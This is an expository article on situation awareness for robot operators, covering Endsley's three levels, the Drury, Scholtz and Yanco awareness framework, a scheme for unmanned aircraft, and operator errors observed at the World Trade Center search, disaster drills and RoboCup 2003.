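# Situation awareness in human-robot interaction: designing so that operators know what their robots are doing

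## What situation awareness is and why robot operators lose it

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Research on human-robot interaction applies the term mainly to people who drive or supervise a robot through cameras and other sensors. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue* (2004), Scholtz, Young and colleagues found that many robots at a 2003 rescue-robot competition in Padova became stuck or tangled in obstacles while their operators could not tell what was holding them. Operators inferred that something was wrong when the video stayed the same although they were commanding the robot to move. At other competitions, operators failed to steer through the course because they did not realise where the camera was pointing.

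The idea of situation awareness came to robotics from aviation, where concern with it goes back to the military aircrews of the First World War. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also applied it to air traffic control, power plants and firefighting, and for some years they disagreed about what the term meant. In a chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's conference volume *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), Lloyd Hitchcock lists definitions that include a "skill" and a "sixth sense".

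### Endsley's three levels

Most robot research now uses the definition that Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, proposed in the late 1980s. In her chapter of the 1994 volume, she defines situation awareness as perceiving the "elements in the environment" within a given space and time, understanding what they mean, and projecting what state they will soon be in.

For example, an operator might be driving a tracked robot up a heap of bricks, with a gauge on the screen showing how far its body is tilted. Perception, which Endsley calls Level 1, is seeing that the gauge reads 35 degrees. Comprehension, Level 2, is understanding that 35 degrees means a robot with a heavy camera mast is about to tip over on loose bricks. Projection, Level 3, is foreseeing that the next command, a turn across the slope, will tip it.

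An operator can fail at any of these points. The screen may have no tilt gauge, or the operator may not look at the gauge because they are searching the video for a victim. A novice may read the angle correctly but not know how far the robot can safely tilt. Endsley notes that novices can match experts at perception and still be far worse at combining what they perceive into an understanding of the situation. An operator who knows that the robot is near its limit may still fail to predict how a turn will affect its balance.

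Endsley restricts situation awareness to the elements that matter for the current task, a set that shrinks and grows as goals change. While the robot squeezes through a gap, the operator needs to know about the few centimetres on either side of it. When the operator reports a victim, the robot's position in the building matters more. Awareness also builds up over time. A gauge reading of 35 degrees means one thing if it has been steady for a minute and another if it was 20 degrees a moment ago. Endsley counts the person's confidence as an important aspect of awareness as well. An operator who knows that the gauge sometimes sticks will treat its reading differently.

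### Workload, trust, mental models and performance

Situation awareness is easy to confuse with workload, the mental effort that a task takes. Heavy workload often harms awareness, because people under stress narrow their attention to a few central things. But two operators can have the same awareness with different workloads. An expert may recognise a dangerous slope at a glance by matching it to patterns in long-term memory, while a novice reaches the same understanding through slow and tiring calculation. Awareness can also be poor when workload is low. An operator with almost nothing to do, watching a robot drive itself down a corridor, may not notice that one of its sensors has failed.

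Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the robot, and it can be high while awareness is poor. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which participants supervised a simulated system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. About half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, relying on the aid while misunderstanding the fault. In principle, an operator may also know exactly what a robot is doing and about to do, but distrust it enough to drive it by hand.

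A mental model is lasting knowledge of how a system works. Endsley links mental models to situation awareness using an account by Holland and colleagues, in which a mental model consists of two functions that a person learns. A categorisation function, P, maps things in the world onto categories in the model. A transition function, T′, describes how the things in the model will change over time. The learner uses T′ to predict the system's state at a later time t₂, compares the prediction with the actual state at t₂, and refines both functions when the prediction is wrong. For the robot on the bricks, P classifies "35 degrees on loose ground" as "about to tip", and T′ predicts that a robot "about to tip" will end up "on its side" if it turns across the slope. Comprehension and projection therefore depend largely on a good mental model.

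A mental model of a robot is different from situation awareness, which Endsley equates with a model of the system's current state. The engineer who built the robot has an excellent mental model of it, but if she walks into the control tent halfway through a search, she has no awareness of its situation until she looks at the displays. A poor or misapplied mental model also causes errors. Endsley describes "representational errors", in which a person picks the wrong model from a few early cues and then interprets all later data to fit it. An operator who has decided that the radio link is bad will take a frozen picture as further evidence of a bad link, when in fact the robot is stuck under a beam.

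Good performance does not prove good awareness either. A robot may roll past a hole in the floor that its operator never saw. An operator may also see the robot begin to slide and understand why, but lack the skill to stop it. In an experiment Endsley published in 1990, awareness was significantly related to performance only among participants with the technical and operational ability to use what they knew. People with poor awareness did not necessarily perform badly if they recognised their ignorance and acted more cautiously. Endsley concludes that good awareness makes good performance more likely but cannot guarantee it.

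Endsley's opposite example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down a commercial airliner. In her reading, the crew wrongly believed that the approaching aircraft was hostile, and their decision to warn it off, then fire if it ignored the warning, followed sensibly from that belief. The distinction between a mistaken belief and a poor decision matters in practice because better training in when to fire would not have corrected the belief. It also bears on the criticism that situation awareness is a circular concept. That criticism is strongest when researchers infer lost awareness from the same mistake they want it to explain.

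### Why distance damages awareness

A person standing on rubble can turn their head, hear a motor strain and feel the slope through their feet. Remote operators lose most of this sensory information, which affects their perception first.

A robot's camera shows a small part of what a person standing there could see, and it may point away from the direction of travel. An operator who has turned the camera left and forgotten will mistake the clear floor in the picture for the floor ahead. The operator cannot see obstacles beside and behind the robot unless it has cameras facing them, and even then must remember to look.

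Size and slope are hard to judge from a picture. A picture alone may not show whether a gap in a wall is wide enough for the robot. One operator at Padova got the robot through extremely tight spaces by pointing a movable camera at its front wheels and comparing them with the obstacles. Operators have no such ready reference for slopes. Scholtz and colleagues observe that an operator with only video has to estimate a slope from subtle visual cues, which takes a lot of mental effort. That effort leaves the operator with less attention for finding victims.

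Sound can replace some of the missing information. Operators at the competition could hear motors revving when a robot was going nowhere, and one said he listened to the audio to learn about movement. But a disaster site may be too noisy for that. In research that Endsley reviews, people who receive sights and sounds at the same rate are also less likely to process the sounds, so an operator absorbed in a video picture may miss a motor that is plainly audible.

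Delay makes even a sharp picture out of date. Suppose that video takes one second to arrive and the robot travels at half a metre per second. When the operator sees the edge of a hole half a metre ahead, the robot is already at the edge, and a stop command will take another second to reach it, which is too late. To drive safely, the operator must project where the robot is now as well as where it will be, or drive slowly enough that the delay doesn't matter.

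Radio links also fail. Scholtz and colleagues often saw wireless interference and degraded video in Padova, where several robot competitions shared one site, and they expect similar conditions at real disasters. Operators were using a still picture as a sign that a robot was stuck, but a picture frozen by a poor link looks much the same. Scholtz and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing the video with feedback from other sensors.

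Stress makes all of these losses worse. Rescue crews work long shifts, and teams are seldom called out, so operators may be out of practice with the robot. Endsley cites the airliner that flew into the Florida Everglades in 1972 while its crew concentrated on a faulty landing-gear indicator and didn't notice they were descending. A robot operator struggling to free a stuck track can similarly stop noticing everything else. People in that state are often sure they are attending to the most important thing, and they can't check this without looking at what they are ignoring.

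### From teleoperation to supervisory control

How much an operator needs to perceive depends on how much of the work the robot does. In teleoperation, the human drives the robot from a distance and makes every movement decision. When Scholtz wrote *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (2003), most people used mobile robots this way, with a video feed and some means of directing the robot's path. If the robot had some autonomy, the user could also set waypoints for it to reach on its own.

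In supervisory control, a human gives a robot goals and oversees it as it acts on its own. Chen and colleagues divide the supervisor's work into five tasks, following Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied such systems. The supervisor plans what the robot should do, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes when necessary to correct it, and learns from the outcome for the next plan. If the planning or instruction is poor, the supervisor has more to monitor and must intervene more often.

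Researchers often describe the range between manual control and full autonomy with a ten-level scale by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the operator, and at level 10 it makes every decision and ignores the operator. The step from level 5 to level 6 is a large one for awareness, because a level 5 robot gives the operator as long as needed to understand its plan, while a level 6 robot goes ahead when the time runs out, even if the operator hasn't understood the plan yet.

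More autonomy relieves the operator of driving, but it also creates the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has only been monitoring is less able to notice a failure and take over. Chen and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a level of autonomy that keeps the workload manageable and the operator aware enough to do the job.

The operator is seldom the only person who deals with a robot, and Scholtz distinguishes five human roles. A supervisor oversees the whole job, perhaps with several robots, and judges whether their actions serve its goals. An operator controls one robot's behaviour by driving it or adjusting how it acts. A mechanic repairs the hardware and then has to check that the repair fixed the robot's behaviour. A teammate works alongside the robot and can give it commands within the supervisor's goals. A bystander shares a space with the robot but has no training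 and little or no control over it. One person may hold several roles in a day, and each role requires different knowledge. For example, an operator needs to know the robot's tilt angle, while a bystander wants to know whether it is going to stop. Researchers also use "operator" more loosely, for whoever most directly drives or supervises the robot. Scholtz later worked with Jill Drury and Holly Yanco on a five-part account of awareness between humans and robots, which also covers what robots know.

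### Awareness as a cycle, and awareness across a team

Endsley treats awareness as the knowledge in one person's head at a given moment. Kip Smith and Peter Hancock, in another chapter of the 1994 volume, object to this static view and define awareness as "adaptive, externally-directed consciousness". They build on psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, in which the environment informs a person's knowledge, knowledge directs action, and action samples or changes the environment, which informs knowledge again. For them, awareness is the stable structure at the centre of this cycle, and it produces both the knowledge and the action.

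Smith and Hancock's main example is the air traffic controller who "loses the picture". Experienced controllers often notice this as it happens, so Smith and Hancock infer that awareness includes the capacity to build the picture and judge whether it is good enough, as well as the picture itself. The inference is not decisive, because Endsley's account already allows for confidence in one's own knowledge, and a controller whose confidence is falling would also notice. Smith and Hancock's second argument is stronger. They hold that people can be called more or less aware only after something outside them has fixed the task and the standard of success, because people who set their own goals moment by moment would always be perfectly aware of whatever they happened to perceive.

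Smith and Hancock sketch a "risk space" for air traffic control to make that standard explicit. Its axes include the separation between two aircraft and their relative velocity, and safety thresholds divide it into regions that each call for one action: proceed, alert the pilots, or take evasive action. A similar space for the robot on the bricks might plot tilt against grip, with a line beyond which the operator should back down. A designer who follows Smith and Hancock would set such thresholds first, then study how operators find things out, for example whether they can turn the camera or nudge the robot forward and see the result soon enough to learn from it.

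Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues argue that situation awareness belongs to a whole system of people and tools, each of which holds a part, rather than to one person. In a search, the operator may know how far the robot is tilting, a structural engineer may know that the slab beneath it is loose, and a map on a laptop may show which rooms the team has covered. Nobody needs the complete picture, but the engineer's warning has to reach the operator before the robot drives onto the slab. A designer would therefore trace where each piece of information is, who needs it, and how and how quickly it reaches them.

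Endsley also allows team members to know different things, but she assesses each person separately. If two people need the same fact, one knowing it does not make up for the other not knowing it. The designer therefore checks a list of what each person needs to know, whereas Stanton and Salmon would examine the connections between people. The lists are easier to turn into questions that an operator can answer, but they can miss a fault in the radio procedure when everyone's display is working as intended.

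Robot researchers have mostly used Endsley's individual account of situation awareness. In *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) found few uses of the perceptual cycle with robots and described work on team awareness in the field as still emerging. They chose the individual account for their own study because, they argued, researchers need to know what one operator requires before they can say how a team should share it.

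## What an operator needs to know about a robot

Endsley's definition requires an operator to perceive the elements that matter for the task, but designers have to work out what those elements are. *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Drury, Scholtz and Yanco, 2003) provides a framework for what people need to understand about the robots they work with and what information the robots need about people's commands. Its case study is an urban search and rescue competition.

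### From group software to robots

The framework grew out of research on computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of software that several people use together. Two people editing a shared document, for example, each need to know that the other is there and which paragraph the other is changing. In her 2001 doctoral thesis, Jill Drury informally defined awareness in such systems as a participant's understanding of another participant's presence, identity and activities.

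Drury, Scholtz and Yanco explain in *Applying CSCW and HCI Techniques to Human-Robot Interaction*, a summary of their project, why they could not simply reuse that definition. Group software connects people with other people, while work with robots may involve one or more people and one or more robots. People also bring at least some free will and thinking ability to joint work, and robots cannot match this.

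The simplest version of the framework, the base case, has one human and one robot working on a task. The human needs to understand the robot's location, activities, status and surroundings. The robot needs information about the commands that direct its activities and the constraints it must operate under.

The relation is asymmetric because the operator and the robot need different things from each other. Suppose an operator orders a robot forward, and the robot is programmed to stay at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle. To behave correctly at a wall, the robot needs only the command, the limit and a distance reading, not the operator's reason for going that way. The operator, however, has to work out that the robot stopped because of the limit rather than a motor failure, and then decide what that means for the search. The definition therefore uses "understanding" for humans but only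 "knowledge" for robots, since a stored command and a stored rule are enough for knowledge in this sense.

The general case covers any number of humans and robots working on a task at the same time. It has five components:

- Human-robot awareness is people's understanding of the robots' locations, identities, activities, status and surroundings, and of how certain that information is.
- Human-human awareness is people's understanding of where their human colleagues are, who they are and what they are doing.
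- Robot-human awareness is the robots' knowledge of people's commands and of any human-imposed constraints that may require a robot to change course or disobey.
- Robot-robot awareness is the robots' knowledge of commands from other robots, of the other robots' tactical plans, and of the coordination they need to reassign tasks among themselves.
- Overall mission awareness is people's understanding of the goals of the joint work and of their progress towards those goals from moment to moment.

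For example, two operators might each be searching one floor of a building with a robot when one robot breaks down. Robot-robot awareness would let the working robot take over the other's unsearched rooms. With human-human awareness, the working robot's operator would know that the other operator is busy with a repair. With mission awareness, both operators would know how much of the building is left to search.

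Researchers have used some components of the framework far more than others. In the competitions that Drury, Scholtz and Yanco analysed, each case involved a single operator whose robots did not coordinate with one another, so all the problems they found concerned human-robot awareness. Their work therefore did little to test the parts of the framework about what robots know.

### Six things to know about a robot

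Human-robot awareness covers identity, location, activities, status, surroundings and certainty. Drury, Keyes and Yanco later gave working definitions for four of these in *LASSOing HRI*. They asked eight people with search and rescue experience to think aloud while driving robots through a test arena, then sorted the participants' remarks by the kind of awareness each revealed.

Identity means knowing which robot is which. An operator who confuses the video windows of two similar robots may send the wrong robot down a ramp. Identity isn't an issue with a single robot, and the think-aloud study left it out.

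Location means where the robot is relative to landmarks, as on a map. One participant complained that when you go down a dead end, "you're not sure where the heck you are". An operator who doesn't know the robot's location could find a victim and still be unable to direct a rescue crew there.

A robot's surroundings are the things immediately around it, especially obstacles. An operator who knows exactly which room the robot is in may still drive it into the door frame.

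A robot's activities include its speed, direction of travel and progress in carrying out a command. Knowing them matters most when the robot is moving on its own. During one run, the experimenters stopped a robot after it drove up a pole attached to a platform, and its operator asked, "What did I do? Crash him?"

Status covers the robot's battery level, the condition of its sensors and parts, the mode it is in, and what it can do in that mode. One participant insisted that the robot would fit through a hole, not realising that "Safe" mode, which slows and stops the robot before it bumps into things, was holding it back.

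Certainty is how much the operator can rely on the rest of the information. For example, if a robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns, the estimate will drift when the wheels slip on gravel. An operator who knows this will look for a landmark before reporting where a victim is.

These distinctions help most when an operator has one kind of awareness but lacks another. Drury and colleagues describe an operator who says the robot isn't hitting anything but won't move. This operator lacks awareness of the robot's status and, if the robot is in fact touching something, of its surroundings too. The coders checked such remarks against videotapes and against maps that observers had made during the runs. A designer who knows which kind of awareness was missing can tell whether the operator needed a clearer display of the robot's mode or of the obstacle.

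Some of the items overlap. In the think-aloud study, activity awareness included the robot's progress towards completing its mission, while overall mission awareness meant the progress of all the humans and robots as a group. The two are hard to tell apart when the group is one person and one robot.

### The 2002 rescue competition

The case study in the 2003 paper came from the rescue competition at the 2002 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The researchers worked from videotapes in their competition studies.

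Competitions gave the researchers less control than a laboratory would have. They had to watch silently and could not ask operators to think aloud, so they interviewed the operators briefly after the runs. The judges gave them score sheets showing where each team found victims and what penalties it received. The operators were the robots' own developers, and Drury and colleagues treated their performance as an upper bound, reasoning that if developers cannot use their own interface, probably no one else can. That is a fair inference about handling the robot, though a firefighter might well be better at deciding where to search.

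The researchers focused their analysis on critical incidents, which they defined as cases of actual or potential damage or harm to the robot, the victims or the environment. An earlier attempt to account for every second of human and robot activity had produced a lot of detail but fewer insights than they had hoped.

The researchers also classify robot systems, listing a robot's sensors separately from its sensor fusion. Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one output, for example by drawing sonar and laser readings on a single map. The distinction matters because more sensors do not necessarily give the operator more awareness.

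Each extra sensor gives the operator another reading to find and interpret. If the system shows the readings in separate windows, the operator has to compare them mentally while driving. One window may show the scene from the robot's viewpoint and another from above, so the operator must also work out how the two views line up. An operator with fewer sensors but a combined display may therefore know more about the robot's surroundings.

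Competition scores are a poor test of how much fusion helps, because teams can differ in their operators as well as in their equipment. A penalty for hitting an obstacle would also be weak evidence of whether the operator knew the robot's location. A team can avoid collisions by driving slowly and covering less ground.

### When information is on the screen and the operator misses it

Drury and colleagues call a failure in this framework an awareness violation, which occurs when "awareness information that should be provided is not provided". Each of the five components has its own type of violation. They report tracing all the critical incidents to such violations. Two incidents from the 2002 competition show why the word "provided" matters in this definition.

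In one incident, an operator had left the robot's camera pointing 90 degrees to the left, and nothing on the interface indicated this. The incident fits the definition because the operator needed the camera's direction to make sense of the picture. That direction is part of the robot's status, but not knowing it also reduced the operator's awareness of the surroundings, because the picture showed what was beside the robot instead of what was ahead.

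In another incident, an operator drove a robot through clear plastic, which is hard to see on video. Sonar detects objects by their echoes, and the operator had not taken in a sonar map on another screen that showed the way was blocked.

If "provided" means that the information was somewhere on the display, the plastic incident involved no violation, which contradicts the claim that every critical incident was due to one. The incident fits the claim under a stricter standard, by which an interface provides information only if the information appears where and when the operator can use it. Designers have good reason to adopt that standard, because an operator who is steering by video cannot keep checking a second screen.

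However, researchers have to set the stricter standard before they examine the incidents. If they decide after a collision that whatever the operator missed had not really been provided, then every collision that follows from ignorance becomes a violation by definition. No evidence could then count against the claim, and it would be circular, as critics say of situation awareness in general.

Accidents can happen without missing awareness. An operator may see an obstacle, understand the danger and still misjudge the turn, or a wheel may break without warning. The coding scheme allowed for such cases, because analysts recorded a type of violation only if one was present. The scheme therefore did not guarantee the finding, but the finding's strength depends on how strictly the analysts judged what the interface "should" have provided. The analysis also started from incidents. Operators may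 have lacked the same information during long periods when nothing went wrong, and without counting those periods, nobody can say how much a violation raises the chance of an accident.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the operators in these incidents lacked awareness of their robots' status, location or immediate surroundings. Drury and colleagues make this claim in the abstract of their summary, but it leaves open what designers should change. The camera incident calls for adding information to the interface, while the plastic incident calls for better presentation of information already there. A later study of awareness failures at the RoboCup 2003 competition used the same framework.

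### A finer scheme for unmanned aircraft

When some of the same researchers turned to unmanned aircraft, they found the framework too coarse. *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness* (Drury, Riek and Rackliffe, 2006) gives the example of an operator who knows exactly where an aircraft is above the ground but does not realise that it is about to collide with another. Saying that this operator has enough awareness of the terrain but none of other aircraft is more useful than calling their awareness good or bad.

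The researchers watched operators at work in realistic situations, interviewed them, and flew four unmanned aircraft of their own to find out what operators need to know. They began with one person and one aircraft, then extended the scheme to many people and many aircraft. The extended version has less evidence behind it because few operators fly several aircraft at once. For that version, the researchers relied partly on what they had seen with ground robots and on launching two of their own aircraft together.

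The new scheme keeps identities and splits or extends most of the other items. The correspondence is roughly as follows.

| Original framework | Aircraft scheme | Example of what the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Location and surroundings | Present position relative to points on the earth, other aircraft, terrain and targets | How far the aircraft is from base, to judge how much power it can spare for a detour |
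| No separate item | Predicted position relative to the same things | Whether the aircraft will soon come too close to another |
| Surroundings | Weather near the aircraft | Whether high winds call for an immediate landing |
| Status | Health | Whether a reading indicates a malfunction |
| Status | Other status | Which camera is in use, because the controls work differently with each type |
| No separate item | Logic of the aircraft's programming | That the aircraft will fly home if it loses contact |
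| Activities and overall mission | Mission, and progress towards completing it | When the aircraft will reach the object it is to watch |
| Certainty | Degree to which the operator can trust the aircraft | How likely it is to carry out a command correctly and send back accurate data |

Different people need different parts of this list. Drury and colleagues apply it to aircraft operators, air traffic controllers and the pilots of nearby manned aircraft. Operators need every item. Controllers need the aircraft's present and predicted positions in full, but they need to know about its health mainly in an emergency, when it has to land at once. Nearby pilots need to know its position mainly when they would have to change course to avoid a collision.

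The researchers then applied the scheme to notes they had already taken at a ten-day course where seven Air Force trainees learned to fly the Desert Hawk, a battery-powered foam aircraft that weighs 7 pounds and has a 4-foot wingspan. It usually flies itself between waypoints, though the operator can send it new ones or take over by remote control. The researchers picked out incidents in which the trainee pilot had trouble completing a mission and matched each to the awareness that was missing or insufficient.

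Four of the ten incidents listed were crashes. Three of the crashes involved weather, and in one of these the wind upset the aircraft too quickly for the pilot to take control. In the fourth, a control surface stuck, and the pilot did not know how the autopilot would respond or whether to trust it to compensate. Another pilot did not realise that the aircraft was stuck in an orbit and had not gone on to its last waypoints. Another zoomed in so far that the map became a blur of pixels, and chose a landing zone on top of a building.

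One night, two pairs of trainees flew two aircraft from separate control stations. Each station displayed only its own aircraft, so neither pair could tell how close the aircraft were to each other or when and where the other pair would land. The trainees shouted questions and ran back and forth between the stations to avoid a collision. In the framework's terms, they were making up for a lack of both human-human awareness and awareness of the aircraft.

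The course also produced a kind of failure that the definition of an awareness violation does not clearly cover. The camera and control displays sometimes gave different altitudes and showed the wrong status for the satellite positioning system. The pilots had plenty of information but could not tell which of it was true. The items for certainty and trust are useful here, because an interface may supply every reading on the list and still leave the operator unable to act if two of the readings conflict.

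Drury and colleagues claim less for this analysis than the earlier work claimed for the competitions. They say more awareness information would have helped the pilot to some degree in each incident, but would not have prevented every problem. They also accept that an interface may contain information and fail to convey it, as happened with the clear plastic. Their evidence cannot show how common each failure was, because they chose cases in which something had gone wrong and some entries in the list stand for many similar events. The same team devised the categories and did the matching, so the exercise shows that the categories are usable, but not that other analysts would apply them in the same way.

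A finer list also gives experimenters something specific to test. In *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, Drury, Richer and colleagues tested a single item, awareness of the aircraft's position relative to points on the earth. Twelve people watched simulated search flights and marked the positions of lost hunters on a paper map. Their marks were off by an average of 54 millimetres when the display set the video within a picture of the terrain, and by 66 millimetres with video alone. The result is evidence about this kind of awareness only, and not about others such as awareness of weather or battery life.

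### How the list fits Endsley's three levels

The 2006 paper criticises Endsley's definition for treating the human as the only intelligent part of the system that needs information, although a robot needs instructions and data too. The paper adds that the definition came from air traffic control, where people mostly share a room, so it covers distant colleagues only if they count as "elements in the environment". Drury and colleagues found that phrase too broad to help them measure an operator's awareness.

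The breadth is partly deliberate. Endsley limits awareness to what matters for the current task, so someone has to work out the relevant elements for each job. The framework for robots identifies many of these elements. It is compatible with Endsley's account because her levels describe how far a person has got in making sense of something, while the framework's items describe what the person is making sense of.

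An operator can therefore reach a different level of situation awareness for each item. For example, an operator may have reached projection for the battery, foreseeing that the robot will stop in the corridor if it searches one more room, but lack even perception of an obstacle behind the robot.

The 2003 framework requires "understanding", which suggests at least Endsley's second level, but none of its human-robot items is explicitly about the future. The aircraft scheme adds predicted positions. An aircraft moves quickly, and the operator needs enough warning to turn it before it reaches a hazard.

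The aircraft scheme fits Endsley's account less well where it includes the logic of the aircraft's programming. Knowing that an aircraft flies home when it loses contact is part of what Endsley calls a mental model, which she separates from situation awareness. The difference affects how a designer reads the Desert Hawk incidents. The researchers list knowledge of the aircraft's logic as missing in three of them, including the stuck orbit, and none of the trainees had flown an unmanned aircraft before the course. A display could have shown the pilot that the aircraft was still circling, but the pilot would need to have learned before take-off what the autopilot does when a control surface jams.

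## What operators missed in rescue competitions, drills and disasters

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue was at the World Trade Center in New York after the attack of 11 September 2001. *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (Casper and Murphy, 2003) draws 17 findings from the data from that search. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) gives performance figures for the robots and their operators. Murphy led the University of South Florida's robot team at the site, and the team also kept the video archive.

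### Searching the rubble of the World Trade Center

Rescuers called the robots out eight times between 11 and 21 September but used them only four times, to look into eight voids, or gaps in the rubble. A robot spent an average of 6 minutes 44 seconds in a void, and never more than 25 minutes, so the record of this search covers roughly an hour of robot time. On one 12-hour shift the team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting.

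Operators drove all the robots by hand. In seven of the eight voids they used tracked robots the size of a shoebox, which received power and commands through a cable. These robots had a colour camera and two-way audio but nothing to measure tilt or distance travelled, so the teams estimated distance from the length of cable in the hole. The video gave no sense of depth and showed nothing to either side. Robots often rolled over something or became trapped against an obstacle just outside the picture. Many voids were full of paper, and the robots sank into it. Something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run.

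Mark Micire, a member of Murphy's team, later analysed the camera footage. On average, the robot spent 8.9% of a run either stranded with its body resting on rubble or, in the case of one model that could change shape, in the wrong shape. Collisions were less common, at about one for every four times a team put a robot into a void. Murphy attributes these errors to missing sensors and poor interfaces.

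Experienced operators also spent about 10% of the small robots' running time adjusting the headlights, even though they knew the camera's automatic brightness correction would cancel out almost any change. They explained afterwards that they were trying anything that might improve their view of an unfamiliar, shattered place. They knew they could not see well enough, but had no useful way to fix this with the robot they were given.

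The most serious error Murphy reports is that searchers missed human remains. One robot's camera showed three sets of remains in a single view: a torso, a head and a hand. Searchers at the site identified only the torso, although many task force members watched the video repeatedly. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tapes, and other people later confirmed them. The evidence was already in the picture, so this was a failure of perception, Endsley's first level of situation awareness, and a wider camera angle or another sensor would not necessarily have helped. Murphy concludes that unaided human perception may not be good enough for this work, especially when people are tired. She suggests software that would enhance the image or draw the searcher's attention to interesting parts of it.

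Nobody knows how often this happened. The police did not allow the team to film the surroundings, so there is generally no outside footage of the robots to compare with their camera footage. Someone also recorded over the tapes from two runs on 12 September. An analyst can tell from a tape that a robot stopped making progress, but not what lay beside it or how many victims nobody has spotted.

A second person, who handled the cable, also helped control the robot. The handler pulled the cable an average of 7.75 times per run to keep it from tangling and another 9.25 times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble, which is more than two pulls a minute in total. The video could therefore change because of a pull as well as the operator's command, and an operator who did not know about a pull could misjudge how well the tracks were moving the robot.

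The only wireless robot sent into the rubble had a safety rope instead of a control cable. Its signal dropped in and out for 1 minute 40 seconds, and seven minutes into the run the team lost contact altogether while the robot was returning to the entrance. The team estimated it was within 30 or 40 feet of the entrance. When they tried to pull it back, the rope broke, and they never recovered the robot.

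### Talking through a disaster drill

Video of the rubble shows what an operator could have seen, but little about how the operator interpreted it. Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004) examined this in *Moonlight in Miami* by analysing speech in a study of five operators who teleoperated robots during a realistic 16-hour disaster response drill for search and rescue teams.

The researchers coded the operators' statements by topic, such as the state of the robot or the environment, and by function, such as reporting or planning. They counted reports on the robot, its position, its surroundings or the information gathered as signs of perception and comprehension, and plans as signs of projection. Under a scheme like this, telling a teammate that the robot is against a wall is reporting, and proposing to back out and try the next opening is planning.

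About half of the statements concerned perception and comprehension. Operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its environment than navigating. In the video, the robots stood still 49% of the time, which Burke and colleagues point out is close to the share of talk about perception and comprehension. This does not establish that operators stopped the robot to work out where it was, because the talking and the stopping could have happened at different times. The researchers left the link between statements and movements for later work.

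Operators had difficulty fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site. They made up for it by asking team members who were there for the information they lacked and working out a search strategy with them. In the awareness framework's terms, people were supplying human-robot awareness that the interface had not. The Desert Hawk trainees did something similar when they ran between control stations, but they had to improvise, whereas the rescue operators were already working in a team. Testing an operator alone in a room with a screen would leave out this source of information, so it would probably make the operator's awareness look worse than it would be in a real search. It also could not show whether a new display made it easier or harder to talk with the team.

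Burke and colleagues are certain that fatigue contributed to the errors they discuss, and think operators probably also lacked a mental model of how a robot "sees". Someone who has crawled through collapsed buildings knows what a doorway looks like from standing or kneeling height, but can find it hard to recognise through a camera a few centimetres off the floor.

The researchers also report that planning correlated very strongly with talk about the state of the environment (r = 0.98) and with reporting (r = 0.93). They take this as confirmation that operators need perception and comprehension before they can plan. That is plausible, but these correlations are weak evidence for it. If each of the five operators supplied one data point, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.72 to almost 1 for the first correlation and roughly 0.27 to almost 1 for the second. If the researchers correlated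 numbers of statements, the pattern could also arise because operators who talked more made both more plans and more remarks about the environment, whether or not one depended on the other. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show which came first, because an operator who has decided to try the next opening may then ask what lies around it.

Speech is also an imperfect record of awareness. An operator may notice a hole and steer round it without saying anything, or confidently describe a wall and be wrong about where it is. Coding what operators say shows what occupies them and what they ask for, but researchers must compare those statements with an independent record of the scene to judge whether they are correct.

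### Counting incidents at RoboCup 2003

Researchers can make that comparison in competition arenas because they can film the robot from outside. At the RoboCup 2003 contest in Padova, 12 of the 13 rescue teams agreed to take part in the study by Scholtz and colleagues. The researchers filmed the operators' screens and the robots, and the judges drew maps of the paths the robots took. Time stamps on the video let the researchers tell exactly where and when each event occurred.

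The contest had three arenas of increasing difficulty. The easiest resembled a slightly damaged office, with overturned furniture, papers and venetian blinds on the floor. The hardest had an upper level with large holes that a robot could fall through, and a floor covered in loose bricks, gravel, rubber tubing and wire. The victims were dummies, some warm and some fitted with tape recorders.

The analysis covers the three highest-placed teams, each with two runs in the semifinals and two in the final, making 12 runs in all. Each team had one operator, who drove by remote control, but the teams' equipment differed greatly:

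- Team A's operator wore video goggles, and turning his head moved whichever of the robot's three cameras he had selected. He could lay sensor information over the picture but mostly used a simpler view.
- Team B's operator had two video pictures on separate displays, one from a movable camera and one from a fixed camera that looked down on the robot and the few inches around it. The laptop interface served only to start the robot. A second robot relayed communications.
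- Team C's operator had a small robot and a larger one. The larger robot carried a laser range finder, sonar, two-way audio and a camera with an all-round view, and the operator could mark victims on a map.

Two coders looked for critical incidents and classified each by the kind of awareness that was missing and the task that went wrong. The counts by task were as follows.

| Type of incident | Team A | Team B | Team C | All teams |
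|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local navigation: the robot slides, slips or bumps into something without much delay | 4 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Obstacle encounter: something hinders the robot, for example by trapping it | 6 | 9 | 11 | 26 |
| Vehicle state: the robot is unstable, on its side or damaged | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 26 | 53 |

The paper's text gives the total as 52, but the figures in its table add up to 53. Scholtz and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is too small to affect any comparison between the teams.

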